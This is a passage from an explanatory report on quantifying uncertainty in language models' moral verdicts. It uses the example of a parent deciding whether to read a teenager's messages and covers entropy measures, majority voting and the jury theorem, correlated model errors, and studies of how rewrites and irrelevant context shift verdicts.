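Some models do this often when the prompt allows it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models 43 moral dilemmas on which no more than 70% of human annotators had chosen the same answer. When offered a neutral option, the models chose it on about 40% to 84% of the dilemmas. In a preliminary test without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The kidney study described earlier found much less indecision, even though the models could choose a coin flip, so the size of this blind spot seems to depend heavily on the task and the wording of the options.

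"Both choices are defensible" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the model can't tell which choice is right, or that it is confident the parent is free to do either. Dickerson and colleagues made a similar distinction when they replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "Both patients are too similar". In the parent's case, an evaluator could split the "undecided" group into "either choice is permissible", "I can't tell" and "it depends on facts you haven't given me".

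Another remedy is to ask for a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, in the claim that reading the messages is permissible. If all ten answers give a credence of 0.6, the average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and all of that uncertainty is expressed within the individual answers. If six answers give a credence of 1 and four give 0, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between answers. Reporting the uncertainty within answers and between answers separately would distinguish these models. The credences would still be only self-reports, and Müller and colleagues found such self-reports poorly calibrated on factual questions.

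### What other methods would do with the ten answers

One alternative is to compare the principles behind the answers. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and used a language model to write five paraphrases of each. Eleven models answered the resulting 50,000 questions. For every answer, a language model then wrote the rule of thumb it appeared to follow, a short statement of what people should or shouldn't do. SaGE converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates a consistency score from how similar these lists are across the paraphrases. Higher scores mean more consistency. (The formula as printed does not give identical rules a score of 1, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values.)

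When Bonagiri and colleagues compared the answers themselves, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score, 0.681, and they concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. Comparing the rules of thumb instead changed the ranking. Llama 2 13B came first with 0.575, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.478, and GPT-4 fell from second place to fifth. On 500 questions, the scores based on rules had a correlation of 0.592 with human judgements of whether answers were equivalent, compared with 0.561 for the scores based on answers.

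For the ten answers about the teenager, SaGE would probably find about four rules, much like the 4–2–2–2 split but with degrees of similarity between them. It would not necessarily separate yes from no. One answer could permit secret reading to save a life and another could forbid it because a betrayed teenager may stop asking for help, yet both could follow the rule "protect your child's life". Grouping answers by rule is useful for studying whether a model has stable principles, but it doesn't help the parent decide whether to open the phone. Because SaGE uses paraphrases, its score also combines variation between wordings with variation between samples.

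Nguyen and colleagues also use degrees of similarity, but they compare the answers directly and drop the groups altogether. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of answers, their score can take this form:

uncertainty = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/n) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ]

The part in brackets is the average similarity of answer i to all the answers, including itself. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the score equals the counting version of semantic entropy, as they prove. Suppose we give the conditional answers a similarity of 0.5 to both "yes" and "no", and ignore the reasons. The average similarity is then 0.7 for each "yes", 0.6 for each conditional answer and 0.3 for each "no". The score is 0.80 bits, compared with 1.37 when the conditional answers form their own group.

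This spares us from assigning the conditional answers to one side, but we still have to justify the 0.5. An automatic measure could give a worse score. ROUGE-L, one of the measures Nguyen and colleagues use, counts words that two texts share in the same order, so it gives "It is permissible to read the messages" and "It is not permissible to read the messages" a similarity of 0.93. Their method beat semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers to factual questions, where answers rarely differ only by a "not". They tested it on single sentences and left longer answers for later work.

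A method that distinguishes answers that contradict each other from answers that merely differ seems better suited to moral advice. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, conference paper, 2027; first appeared July 2026) groups answers that entail each other, then also uses one-way entailment and contradiction, which semantic entropy discards. When a specific answer entails a more general one but not the reverse, the method adds the general answer's share to the specific answer's. It then calculates the entropy over the most specific answers and multiplies it by 1 plus the fraction of pairs that contradict each other.

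In the parent's case, "only after asking the teenager first" entails "no, not secretly", so the two plain "no" answers count towards the conditional answer. This leaves three groups, with shares of 0.4 (yes, life), 0.2 (yes, responsibility) and 0.4 (ask first), and an entropy of 1.52 bits. The two "yes" groups are compatible, but each contradicts "ask first", so two of the three pairs conflict. The final score is 1.52 × (1 + ⅔), or 2.54 bits.

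The multiplier separates cases that ordinary entropy treats alike. A model that always said yes but gave each of the two reasons half the time would score 1 bit, while one that said yes half the time and no half the time would score 2. Adding the plain "no" answers to "ask first" is harder to defend, because someone who says no to secret reading may not agree to reading after a conversation. The result still depends on the question. If we asked about reading the messages at all, "only after asking" would count as a qualified yes, and the links between the answers would change.

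Dong and colleagues found that their score ranked first on average across four sets of factual questions and eight models, with an AUROC up to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's. They tested only short answers. They note that the method can't represent defeasible inference, in which a conclusion holds unless something overrides it. Much moral reasoning has this form. For example, a parent's responsibility for a minor may justify reading the messages unless the teenager has already agreed to see a counsellor.

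### The objection that this is all clustering

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen, Da, Liu and Wei criticized this whole family of methods in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*. Unsupervised clustering sorts data into groups without labels that mark the correct groups. They argue that semantic entropy does this directly, by sorting answers and measuring how concentrated they are, and that related methods do it indirectly. Such methods can show that answers belong together but not that they are true, so a model that consistently makes the same mistake appears certain.

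As evidence that the scores are arbitrary, they had Qwen2.5-32B answer QASC, a set of school science questions, and listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and from a method based on a network of similarities between answers had a Jaccard similarity of 0.134. Jaccard similarity is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list had 100 questions, they would share about 24, whereas two random lists would share about 10, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.05. With lists of the top 30%, the similarity rises to 0.266, but random lists would have a similarity of 0.18.

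The two methods therefore agree more than chance would predict, but much less than one would hope from two measures of the same thing. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and it doesn't show which method is wrong. The methods may also be measuring different things, as the four groupings of the parent's answers do. Low agreement is a serious problem for someone who wants to treat the model's uncertainty as a single quantity, but less so for someone who has said which kind of disagreement they want to measure.

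Chen and colleagues also describe what they call the judge problem. Nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be about a question, so researchers check uncertainty scores against whether the answers are correct. But to assess open-ended answers, they rely on another fallible judge, such as a word-overlap threshold or a second language model. Changing the threshold can change which uncertainty method ranks best.

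On factual questions, Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the methods are blind to reality. When only one answer can be right, disagreement among samples guarantees some error, as Tomov and colleagues proved, and the AUROCs near 0.8 reported earlier could hardly have arisen by chance. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate such averages and that the dangerous errors are the consistent ones. This is a fair reply for anyone who, like the parent, relies on a single answer.

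Judging answers to moral questions involves two tasks of different difficulty. The first is deciding whether an answer is yes, no or something else. With a written list of verdicts, this is classification rather than unsupervised clustering, and people can check it by reading the answers (the section on testing covers how well they agree). The second is deciding whether the verdict is correct, which no grouping rule helps with.

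Chen and colleagues recommend testing methods first on code and mathematics, then breaking open-ended answers into small claims that outside sources can verify, such as whether a drug dose is safe or a legal citation is real. This approach can handle part of the parent's question, such as whether secret monitoring prevents self-harm. But no database or theorem prover can verify that life outweighs privacy, and passing a mathematics test doesn't show that a method can detect moral errors. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring a model's own belief is useful in research, even if it is a poor safeguard. Any grouping of the ten answers can at most describe how the model's verdicts vary.

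### Choosing the rule

Researchers should choose the grouping to suit the decision at stake, and should do so before drawing any samples. Someone who has already seen the ten answers can pick a grouping that gives as little as 0.72 bits or as much as 1.92, depending on whether they want the model to look certain or uncertain. If the parent is deciding whether to open the phone tonight without saying anything, the conditional answers count as "no" and the split is 6–4. If a school is deciding what general guidance to give parents, asking first is a separate policy and the split is 6–2–2. If the aim is to predict how the model will judge other cases, researchers should also group the answers by the reasons given.

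A rule written in advance also has to cover answers with conditions, answers that call both choices defensible, refusals, and answers whose reasons contradict their verdict. The researcher can collect a few trial answers to see which of these come up, then discard them.

It is also worth reporting at least two groupings, the one chosen in advance and the most plausible alternative. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does something similar, using several versions of a model to judge whether two answers match. It builds a finer grouping from the matches found by every version, and a coarser one from the matches found by at least one. For moral answers, a researcher can do the same by hand and publish the counts for the finest grouping, because readers can merge its groups but can't split those of a coarser grouping. For the parent's question, the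 report could read: "Of 10 answers, 6 were 'yes' (4 citing life, 2 citing parental responsibility), 2 were 'only after asking', and 2 were 'no'. Verdict entropy was 0.97 bits with conditional answers counted as rejecting secret reading, and 1.37 bits with them counted separately."

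## Taking a majority vote over moral verdicts

A parent who asks whether to read a teenager's messages probably wants one answer rather than a set of counts. Self-consistency voting gives one by returning the most frequent verdict. Voting has made models more accurate at arithmetic. On the parent's question, the majority of 41 samples would also be more likely to be right than a single sample if each sample were more likely to be right than wrong and the samples' errors were independent.

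### Why voting works on many factual questions

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the standard explanation in 1785. In the modern version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, under two conditions:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
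- **Independence:** whether one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. For n voters who are each right with probability p, it is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a vote of three is right 65% of the time and a vote of 41 is right 90% of the time.

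With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that it only has to be more likely than each wrong answer. This helps in arithmetic, where different mistakes tend to produce different numbers. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example in which a model has answered a question 20 times and was right eight times. We draw nine of the 20 answers at random and take a vote:

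| How the 12 wrong answers divide | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| All the same | 20.5% |
| Evenly between two wrong answers | 53.7% |
| All different | 97.8% |

The middle row, where their method is applied to a question with three possible answers, is the best case when the verdicts are "permissible", "wrong" and "undecided". Incorrect answers can then be split between only two verdicts. If the prompt allows only yes or no, all incorrect answers are the same and the first row applies.

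The theorem also assumes that there is a fact about which option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fact need not be objective in the moral realist's sense. It could depend on a moral standard that a society has constructed, provided the standard existed before the vote. We therefore can't meet this assumption by defining the right verdict as the majority verdict among the samples.

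### Samples share the model's biases

If every sample starts a new conversation, then for a fixed model, prompt and temperature, the samples are as independent as tosses of the same coin. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that this independence holds only given the model's chance of being right on that particular question. We usually don't know that chance, and it varies from question to question.

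Suppose a model gives the right verdict in 90% of its samples on 70% of moral questions, and in only 10% of its samples on the rest. A randomly chosen sample is right 66% of the time. A majority vote of 41 samples is right 70% of the time, and adding more samples won't change that, because the vote almost always succeeds on the first group of questions and almost always fails on the second. If each sample instead had an independent 66% chance of being right on every question, the vote would be right 98% of the time.

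The samples in this example are independent given the model's tendency on each question, but not given the truth. Suppose "permissible" is the right verdict on the parent. Before we see any samples, each has a 34% chance of being wrong. If the first sample is wrong, the model probably tends to get this question wrong, so the chance that the second sample is also wrong rises to 74%.

Human voters have the same problem. Jurors who vote in secret don't influence one another, but a lying witness can mislead all of them. For a model, the common causes include its training text, its post-training and the wording of the prompt. We can restore independence by holding all of these fixed, but the competence condition then requires the model to be right in more than half of its samples on this particular question, which is what we wanted to find out. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability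 justifies both of Condorcet's conditions.

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he was criticizing the use of a memory to confirm itself. Repeated sampling is similar, except that a second sample tells us a little more about how the model divides its verdicts. Once we know that division accurately, further samples are as useless as extra copies of the paper.

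Voting can remove errors that the samples don't share. If a model mistakes a teenager for an adult in one sample out of ten, the other nine will usually outvote that one.

### What a vote does to a close case

Suppose 55% of a model's samples say yes, the parent may read the messages, and 45% say no. The formula above gives the chance that a vote returns "yes":

| Samples in the vote | Chance of "yes" | Entropy of the returned verdict (bits) |
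|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.99 |
| 11 | 63% | 0.95 |
| 41 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 401 | 98% | 0.15 |

The model's answers are almost evenly split in every row. A majority vote over 401 samples gives a stable verdict, but the extra samples add no facts about the family and no moral evidence. They only show more reliably which side of 50% the model's share is on. Someone who saw only the voted verdicts would think the model was nearly certain.

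Treating the samples as independent advisers makes this mistake much worse. If each adviser is right 55% of the time and we start from even odds, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. With 401 samples, a typical split is 221 to 180. That margin of 41 gives odds of about 3,700 to 1 in favour of a verdict that the model rejects in 45% of its answers.

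### Evidence that voting can lower accuracy

If a model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong, voting makes the model wrong more reliably. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, August 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models without reasoning modes answered each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7.

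Compared with taking a single sample, a majority vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. For example, if a model chooses the right option in 30% of its samples and one wrong option in 50%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote of 64 is right only about 3% of the time. Average accuracy over all the questions still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy on fewer questions than it lowered, but by larger amounts.

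High agreement among the samples did not show which questions a majority vote would get right. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

Llama's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and both models are far weaker than current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often voting hurts a frontier model. But stronger models also make consistent errors. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of the models' errors, 60% came with a consistency score of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the question.

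More sampling may not reveal the right answer either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three open reasoning models. When the vote over 16 samples was wrong, the right answer appeared among those samples only 43% of the time. Eight more answers from the same model rarely produced a majority for a different answer.

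Researchers need an answer key to count the questions on which voting makes a right verdict less likely. If a model answers "yes" to the parent's question 55% of the time, taking the majority of 401 answers raises the chance of a right verdict from 55% to 98% when "yes" is right, and lowers it from 45% to 2% when "no" is right. A researcher would see the same samples, the same winning answer and the same gain in stability in both cases.

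### The case for voting

Majority voting makes verdicts more consistent, which is a reason to use it even if it doesn't make them more accurate. If two parents in identical situations consult this model, they get opposite verdicts from single samples about half the time. A majority vote over 41 samples reduces this to 38%, and one over 401 samples reduces it to 4%. A random draw is a poor reason to give two families different advice, and a school or company that uses the model may have to explain why it treated them differently.

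This reason for voting is procedural rather than epistemic. In a democracy, procedural reasons include each citizen's claim to an equal say. A model's sampled answers have no such claim, so the argument here rests on fairness to the people who ask the model questions.

Greedy decoding would also treat like cases alike, but it can return a verdict that the model gives in only about a third of its samples (see the section on temperature). A majority vote at least returns the most common verdict.

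However, a vote can exaggerate small differences between cases. Suppose a trivial detail of a second family's situation lowers the share of "yes" from 55% to 45%. With single samples, the two families have slightly different chances of hearing "yes". With a majority vote over 401 samples, the first family almost always hears "yes" and the second almost always hears "no". Consistency is also a disadvantage if the majority verdict is wrong, because nearly every parent then gets the wrong advice.

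### Majorities for reasons and for verdicts

A majority vote over verdicts ignores the reasons behind them, which may conflict. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers into formal logic to find contradictions. One of its dilemmas concerns an employee who has repeatedly broken company policy but shows genuine remorse. In one response, strictly following policy is the only right course, while in another, exploring alternatives is a universal obligation.

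A majority can even accept all the premises of an argument and reject its conclusion. Suppose a model permits secret reading only if the risk of self-harm is serious and a serious risk outweighs privacy, and 30 samples divide as follows:

| Samples | Is the risk serious? | Does a serious risk outweigh privacy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| 10 | Yes | No | Wrong |
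| 10 | No | Yes | Wrong |

Two thirds of the samples accept each premise, and the premises together imply "permissible", yet two thirds of the samples conclude "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion depends roughly on which the voters judge more reliably. We can't measure this reliability for a moral question, but separating the premises is still useful because the parent may know things about the teenager that settle the first one.

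### Alternatives to a single voted verdict

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to tell the parent that 55% of the answers were yes and 45% were no. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows how much the majority's reliability can depend on the split. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6.

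They also warn against treating every split as a failure. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will disagree with it about 61% of the time. These figures hold only if there is a right answer and the advisers are independent, so they don't apply to repeated samples on the parent's question. Reporting the share of answers that gave each verdict assumes only that the prompt, the settings and the rule for grouping answers were reasonable. The main danger is that a parent will mistake a 55% share for the probability that reading the messages is permissible.

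A system could decline to give a verdict unless at least 70% of the samples agree. For the model that says "yes" 55% of the time, the system would then decline about 97% of the time with 41 samples. With ten samples, it would decline only 63% of the time, and would return "yes" 27% of the time and "no" 10%. The rule therefore needs a fairly large sample.

Withholding a verdict when the vote is close assumes that close votes indicate unreliable or arbitrary verdicts. It doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. Without an answer key, nobody can tune the threshold for accuracy, so whoever sets it has to judge whether an arbitrary verdict is worse for the parent than none. A system that declines can still set out the considerations on each side.

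**Polling different models.** Samples from several models might share fewer biases than samples from one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions. The usual explanation is that partly independent errors cancel out. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) concludes that combining models helps only to the extent that their errors are uncorrelated.

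Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation among models that judged which of two responses was better. They convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the 41 samples from the imaginary model that is right 66% of the time count as about 1.6.

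Adding weaker models can increase independence without improving the verdict. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones, the effective number of independent models rose to 3.8. But on one dataset the panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. Ma and Zhang found no clear gain from using a pair of models instead of the stronger one alone.

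All these studies identified shared errors by comparing answers with trusted labels. Contested moral questions have no such labels, so we can measure how often models disagree but not how often they are wrong together. Polling models therefore means assuming that their moral biases differ enough to cancel out, although developers may train them on similar text and towards similar standards of conduct. The result also depends on which models we poll.

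When a parent asks for advice, the share of answers supporting each verdict and the main reasons given seem more useful than a majority verdict. Voting is easier to justify when an organisation must apply one rule to everyone, provided it also records the split and can correct the rule if the majority turns out to be wrong.

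## Testing whether the spread predicts anything

Without right answers, nobody can check whether verdict entropy is higher when a verdict is wrong. Entropy might still predict something observable, such as which verdicts will change when morally irrelevant details of a case change, or which cases people disagree about. Researchers can also check whether a model's verdicts on related cases contradict each other, which can expose errors that entropy misses.

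### Do divided verdicts change more easily?

If a model is almost evenly divided on a case, a small shift in the odds should be enough to change its usual verdict. Suppose an irrelevant edit to the parent's story cuts the odds of "permissible" to a third of what they were. A share of 55% falls to 29%, which reverses the majority, but a share of 95% falls only to 86%. If irrelevant edits shift the odds by about the same factor in every case, the verdicts with the highest entropy will be the most likely to change. The parent could then take high entropy as a sign that the advice may depend on how they told the story, but low entropy wouldn't show that the advice is right.

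Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, two retold the story from another point of view, and six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

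To measure the spread, the researchers drew 15 verdicts from each model on each post in a subset of 200, at temperature 0.4. They divided the entropy of these verdicts by its maximum for five possible verdicts, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The other columns show how often each change produced a different verdict.

| Model | Mean normalised entropy | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive lines | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt | Free advice |
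|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| **All four** | **0.087** | **7.5%** | **24.3%** | **10.8%** | **22.8%** | **22.5%** | **55.0%** |

These entropies are low. One dissenting verdict out of 15 gives an entropy of 0.15, so GPT-4.1 would have the same average if it dissented once on a little over a quarter of the posts and never on the rest. The low temperature probably contributed to the low entropies.

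For each model, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared a post's entropy with how often the rewrites changed its verdict. To avoid using the same run for both numbers, they took the original verdict from the first run and calculated the entropy from the other 14. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so entropy accounted for between 5% and 24% of the variation. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures may come from using the same runs for both numbers, which could inflate the correlation, but that is a guess.

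Even the lower correlations partly reflect chance. If a model is split 80 to 20 on a post, two verdicts on exactly the same text differ 32% of the time. Entropy would therefore predict changed verdicts even if the rewrites had no effect. The study's fitted curves suggest how much this matters:

| Normalised entropy | Split, if two verdicts compete | Two verdicts on the same text differ | Predicted rate of change after a rewrite |
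|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98 to 2 | 3% | 15% to 25% |
| 0.4 | 65 to 35 | 45% | 35% to 55% |

The predicted rate is about what chance alone would produce for the more divided posts, but several times higher than chance for posts on which the model seemed almost certain. A parent who gets the same verdict 15 times therefore can't assume that it would stay the same if they described the situation differently. To separate the effect of an edit from chance, one could draw 50 answers before the edit and 50 after it, and compare the share of each verdict instead of single verdicts.

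Surface edits may also matter slightly more than Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude. They argue that these edits caused no more changes than ordinary inconsistency, because three runs on the original post failed to agree in 8.3% of cases. But three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than a single new verdict is to differ from their majority. If the model's answers vary between two verdicts, a new verdict differs from the majority only one third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree. Chance would therefore explain changes in about 3% to 6% of cases, compared with the 7.5% observed.

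The changes in point of view had a much larger effect, but they may be morally relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem. The prompts for the retold posts also replaced the forum's verdict labels with plainer ones, so the 24.3% combines the effects of narration and labelling.

Persuasive lines are also hard to classify, since other people's opinions can be evidence, but some of their effects were surprising. In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The same three blamed the narrator when the rewrite replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

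### Changing the instructions

The last three columns of the table come from 100 unedited posts, chosen so that the four verdicts about blame were equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of unstable verdicts, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those for edited posts.

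GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy of the four models, but it was also the most sensitive to where the instructions appeared. Moving them from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to control a model's behaviour, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

The 55% for free advice is less reliable, because someone had to decide which verdict each reply expressed. Two people labelled a sample of 100 replies and agreed on 66.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. When the labellers only had to decide whether a reply blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7%, with a kappa of 0.76.

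The language model that labelled the full set did worse. On the 59 replies left after duplicates were removed, it agreed with one person on 47.5% of the five-way labels and with the other on 55.9%, according to an appendix. It classified 40% of replies as giving no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for the people. Many of the apparent changes may therefore be labelling errors. The model's two-way labels matched the human ones much better (kappa 0.79 to 0.90), which is a good reason to sort free-form advice to the parent into a few broad groups.

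Reasoning models were also sensitive to the instructions, which changed 19.4% of the verdicts from o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B on a larger sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites. In the three models whose reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across all the instructions 37.9% of the time on posts where the model always rechecked its conclusion, and 76.2% of the time where it never did. Rechecking seems to happen on borderline cases, so it could help to identify them without repeated sampling.

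### Consistent models that disagree with each other

On average, two of the four models disagreed on 29% of posts, and the most similar pair disagreed on 23%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore disagreed with each other on at least 23% of posts, although each gave the same verdict nearly every time it was asked about a given post.

If each post has a single right verdict, at most one of the two models can be right when they disagree. One of them must then be wrong on at least 11% of the posts, even though it hardly ever changes its answer. The comparison doesn't show which one. This argument doesn't hold if several verdicts can be correct. Some of the disagreements are also between neighbouring labels, such as blaming the narrator and blaming everyone.

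### Irrelevant stories and long conversations

A conversation may also contain material that has nothing to do with the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories or pictures before moral questions. They used 30 texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In the MoralChoice scenarios, the text came first and the dilemma was described as happening "later", so that the two would seem less connected.

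The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In scenarios with one clearly better action, unpleasant texts lowered its average probability of choosing the action that follows a common moral rule by more than 30 percentage points. Pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so part of the effect came from adding any text. The largest average drop for any model, measured relative to its results with neutral texts, was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected on two of the three sets of questions. Images had much weaker effects than texts.

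Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that an earlier unpleasant experience might have put the user in a bad mood, and then about what someone in a bad mood would probably do. Shaw and colleagues did not test whether the more divided verdicts moved further, so their results show that irrelevant context can shift verdicts, but not that entropy predicts when it will.

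Longer conversations can produce larger shifts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. But these changes may have been reasonable responses to the other model's arguments.

In a closer test of incidental influence, models read long political texts without anyone trying to persuade them. Across six models, the reading changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of answers to political survey questions. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of the text may matter as well as its specific claims. The parent's fifty answers from fifty new conversations therefore may not reliably predict the verdict they would get at the end of a long one.

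### Are models divided where people are?

Another test is whether a model's verdicts vary most on the cases people disagree about. If they do, the parent could infer from high entropy that people disagree about secret reading, which is useful to know. The entropy wouldn't show which side is right, and a model that gives a firm answer to a contested question could still be correct.

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions, including age, the number of lives at stake and whether the car has to swerve. They read the models' probabilities for answering "Case 1" or "Case 2" instead of sampling answers.

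Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were less so, whatever the dilemma was about. People strongly preferred to save more lives but were much less certain whether the car should swerve, while most models were about equally confident on both. The entropy of a verdict may therefore depend more on which model gives it than on how contested the question is.

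Kwon and colleagues also split the total entropy into the average entropy within a scenario and the mutual information, as with the clarified versions of the parent's case but with scenarios in place of clarifications. Three imaginary models facing two scenarios show the difference:

| Model | "Case 1" in scenario A | "Case 1" in scenario B | Total entropy (bits) | Average within a scenario | Mutual information |
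|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the scenario | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Always unsure | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks "Case 1" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kwon and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the model's choice depends on the scenario, so a high value does not indicate ignorance. Other studies use the term for how much predictions vary between different versions of a model, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

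They then applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections a model uses to relate one part of the text to another. To compare models with people, they calculated the average effect of each of the nine attributes on who was spared, then measured the distance between each model's nine averages and the human ones. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one didn't change. For Llama 3.1 70B, the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

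In Kwon and colleagues' own breakdown, the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed, which makes it doubtful that the models moved closer to human judgement because they became less overconfident, as the paper concludes. Mutual information did rise, and models with larger increases tended to move closer to people. Dropout seems to have made the models' choices depend more on the scenario, perhaps because the models favoured one case number less.

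A model can also match human averages without being calibrated. Suppose 90% of people would spare the younger group in one scenario and 50% would in another, for an average of 70%. A model that spares the younger group 50% of the time in the first scenario and 90% in the second has the same average, so its distance from people is zero, even though its answers are least consistent in the scenario where people mostly agree. Testing calibration would also require right answers to compare against, and the Moral Machine records only what people preferred.

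Models match people less well on how often their choices are close. Sauter and Schirmer found that the share of scenarios with a near-even split was 0.6 for people and 0.2 or less for the Claude 4.5 and GPT series. Some other models were often undecided, but their indecision seemed random rather than a response to real ambiguity in the scenarios. Models also give less varied reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that the values people mentioned when explaining their judgements had higher entropy than those models mentioned, at every level of human agreement.

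The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues suggests that it is easier to get a model to express indecision than to get it to do so when people are undecided. After training on 3,960 choices by 132 people, four open models often chose the coin flip. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

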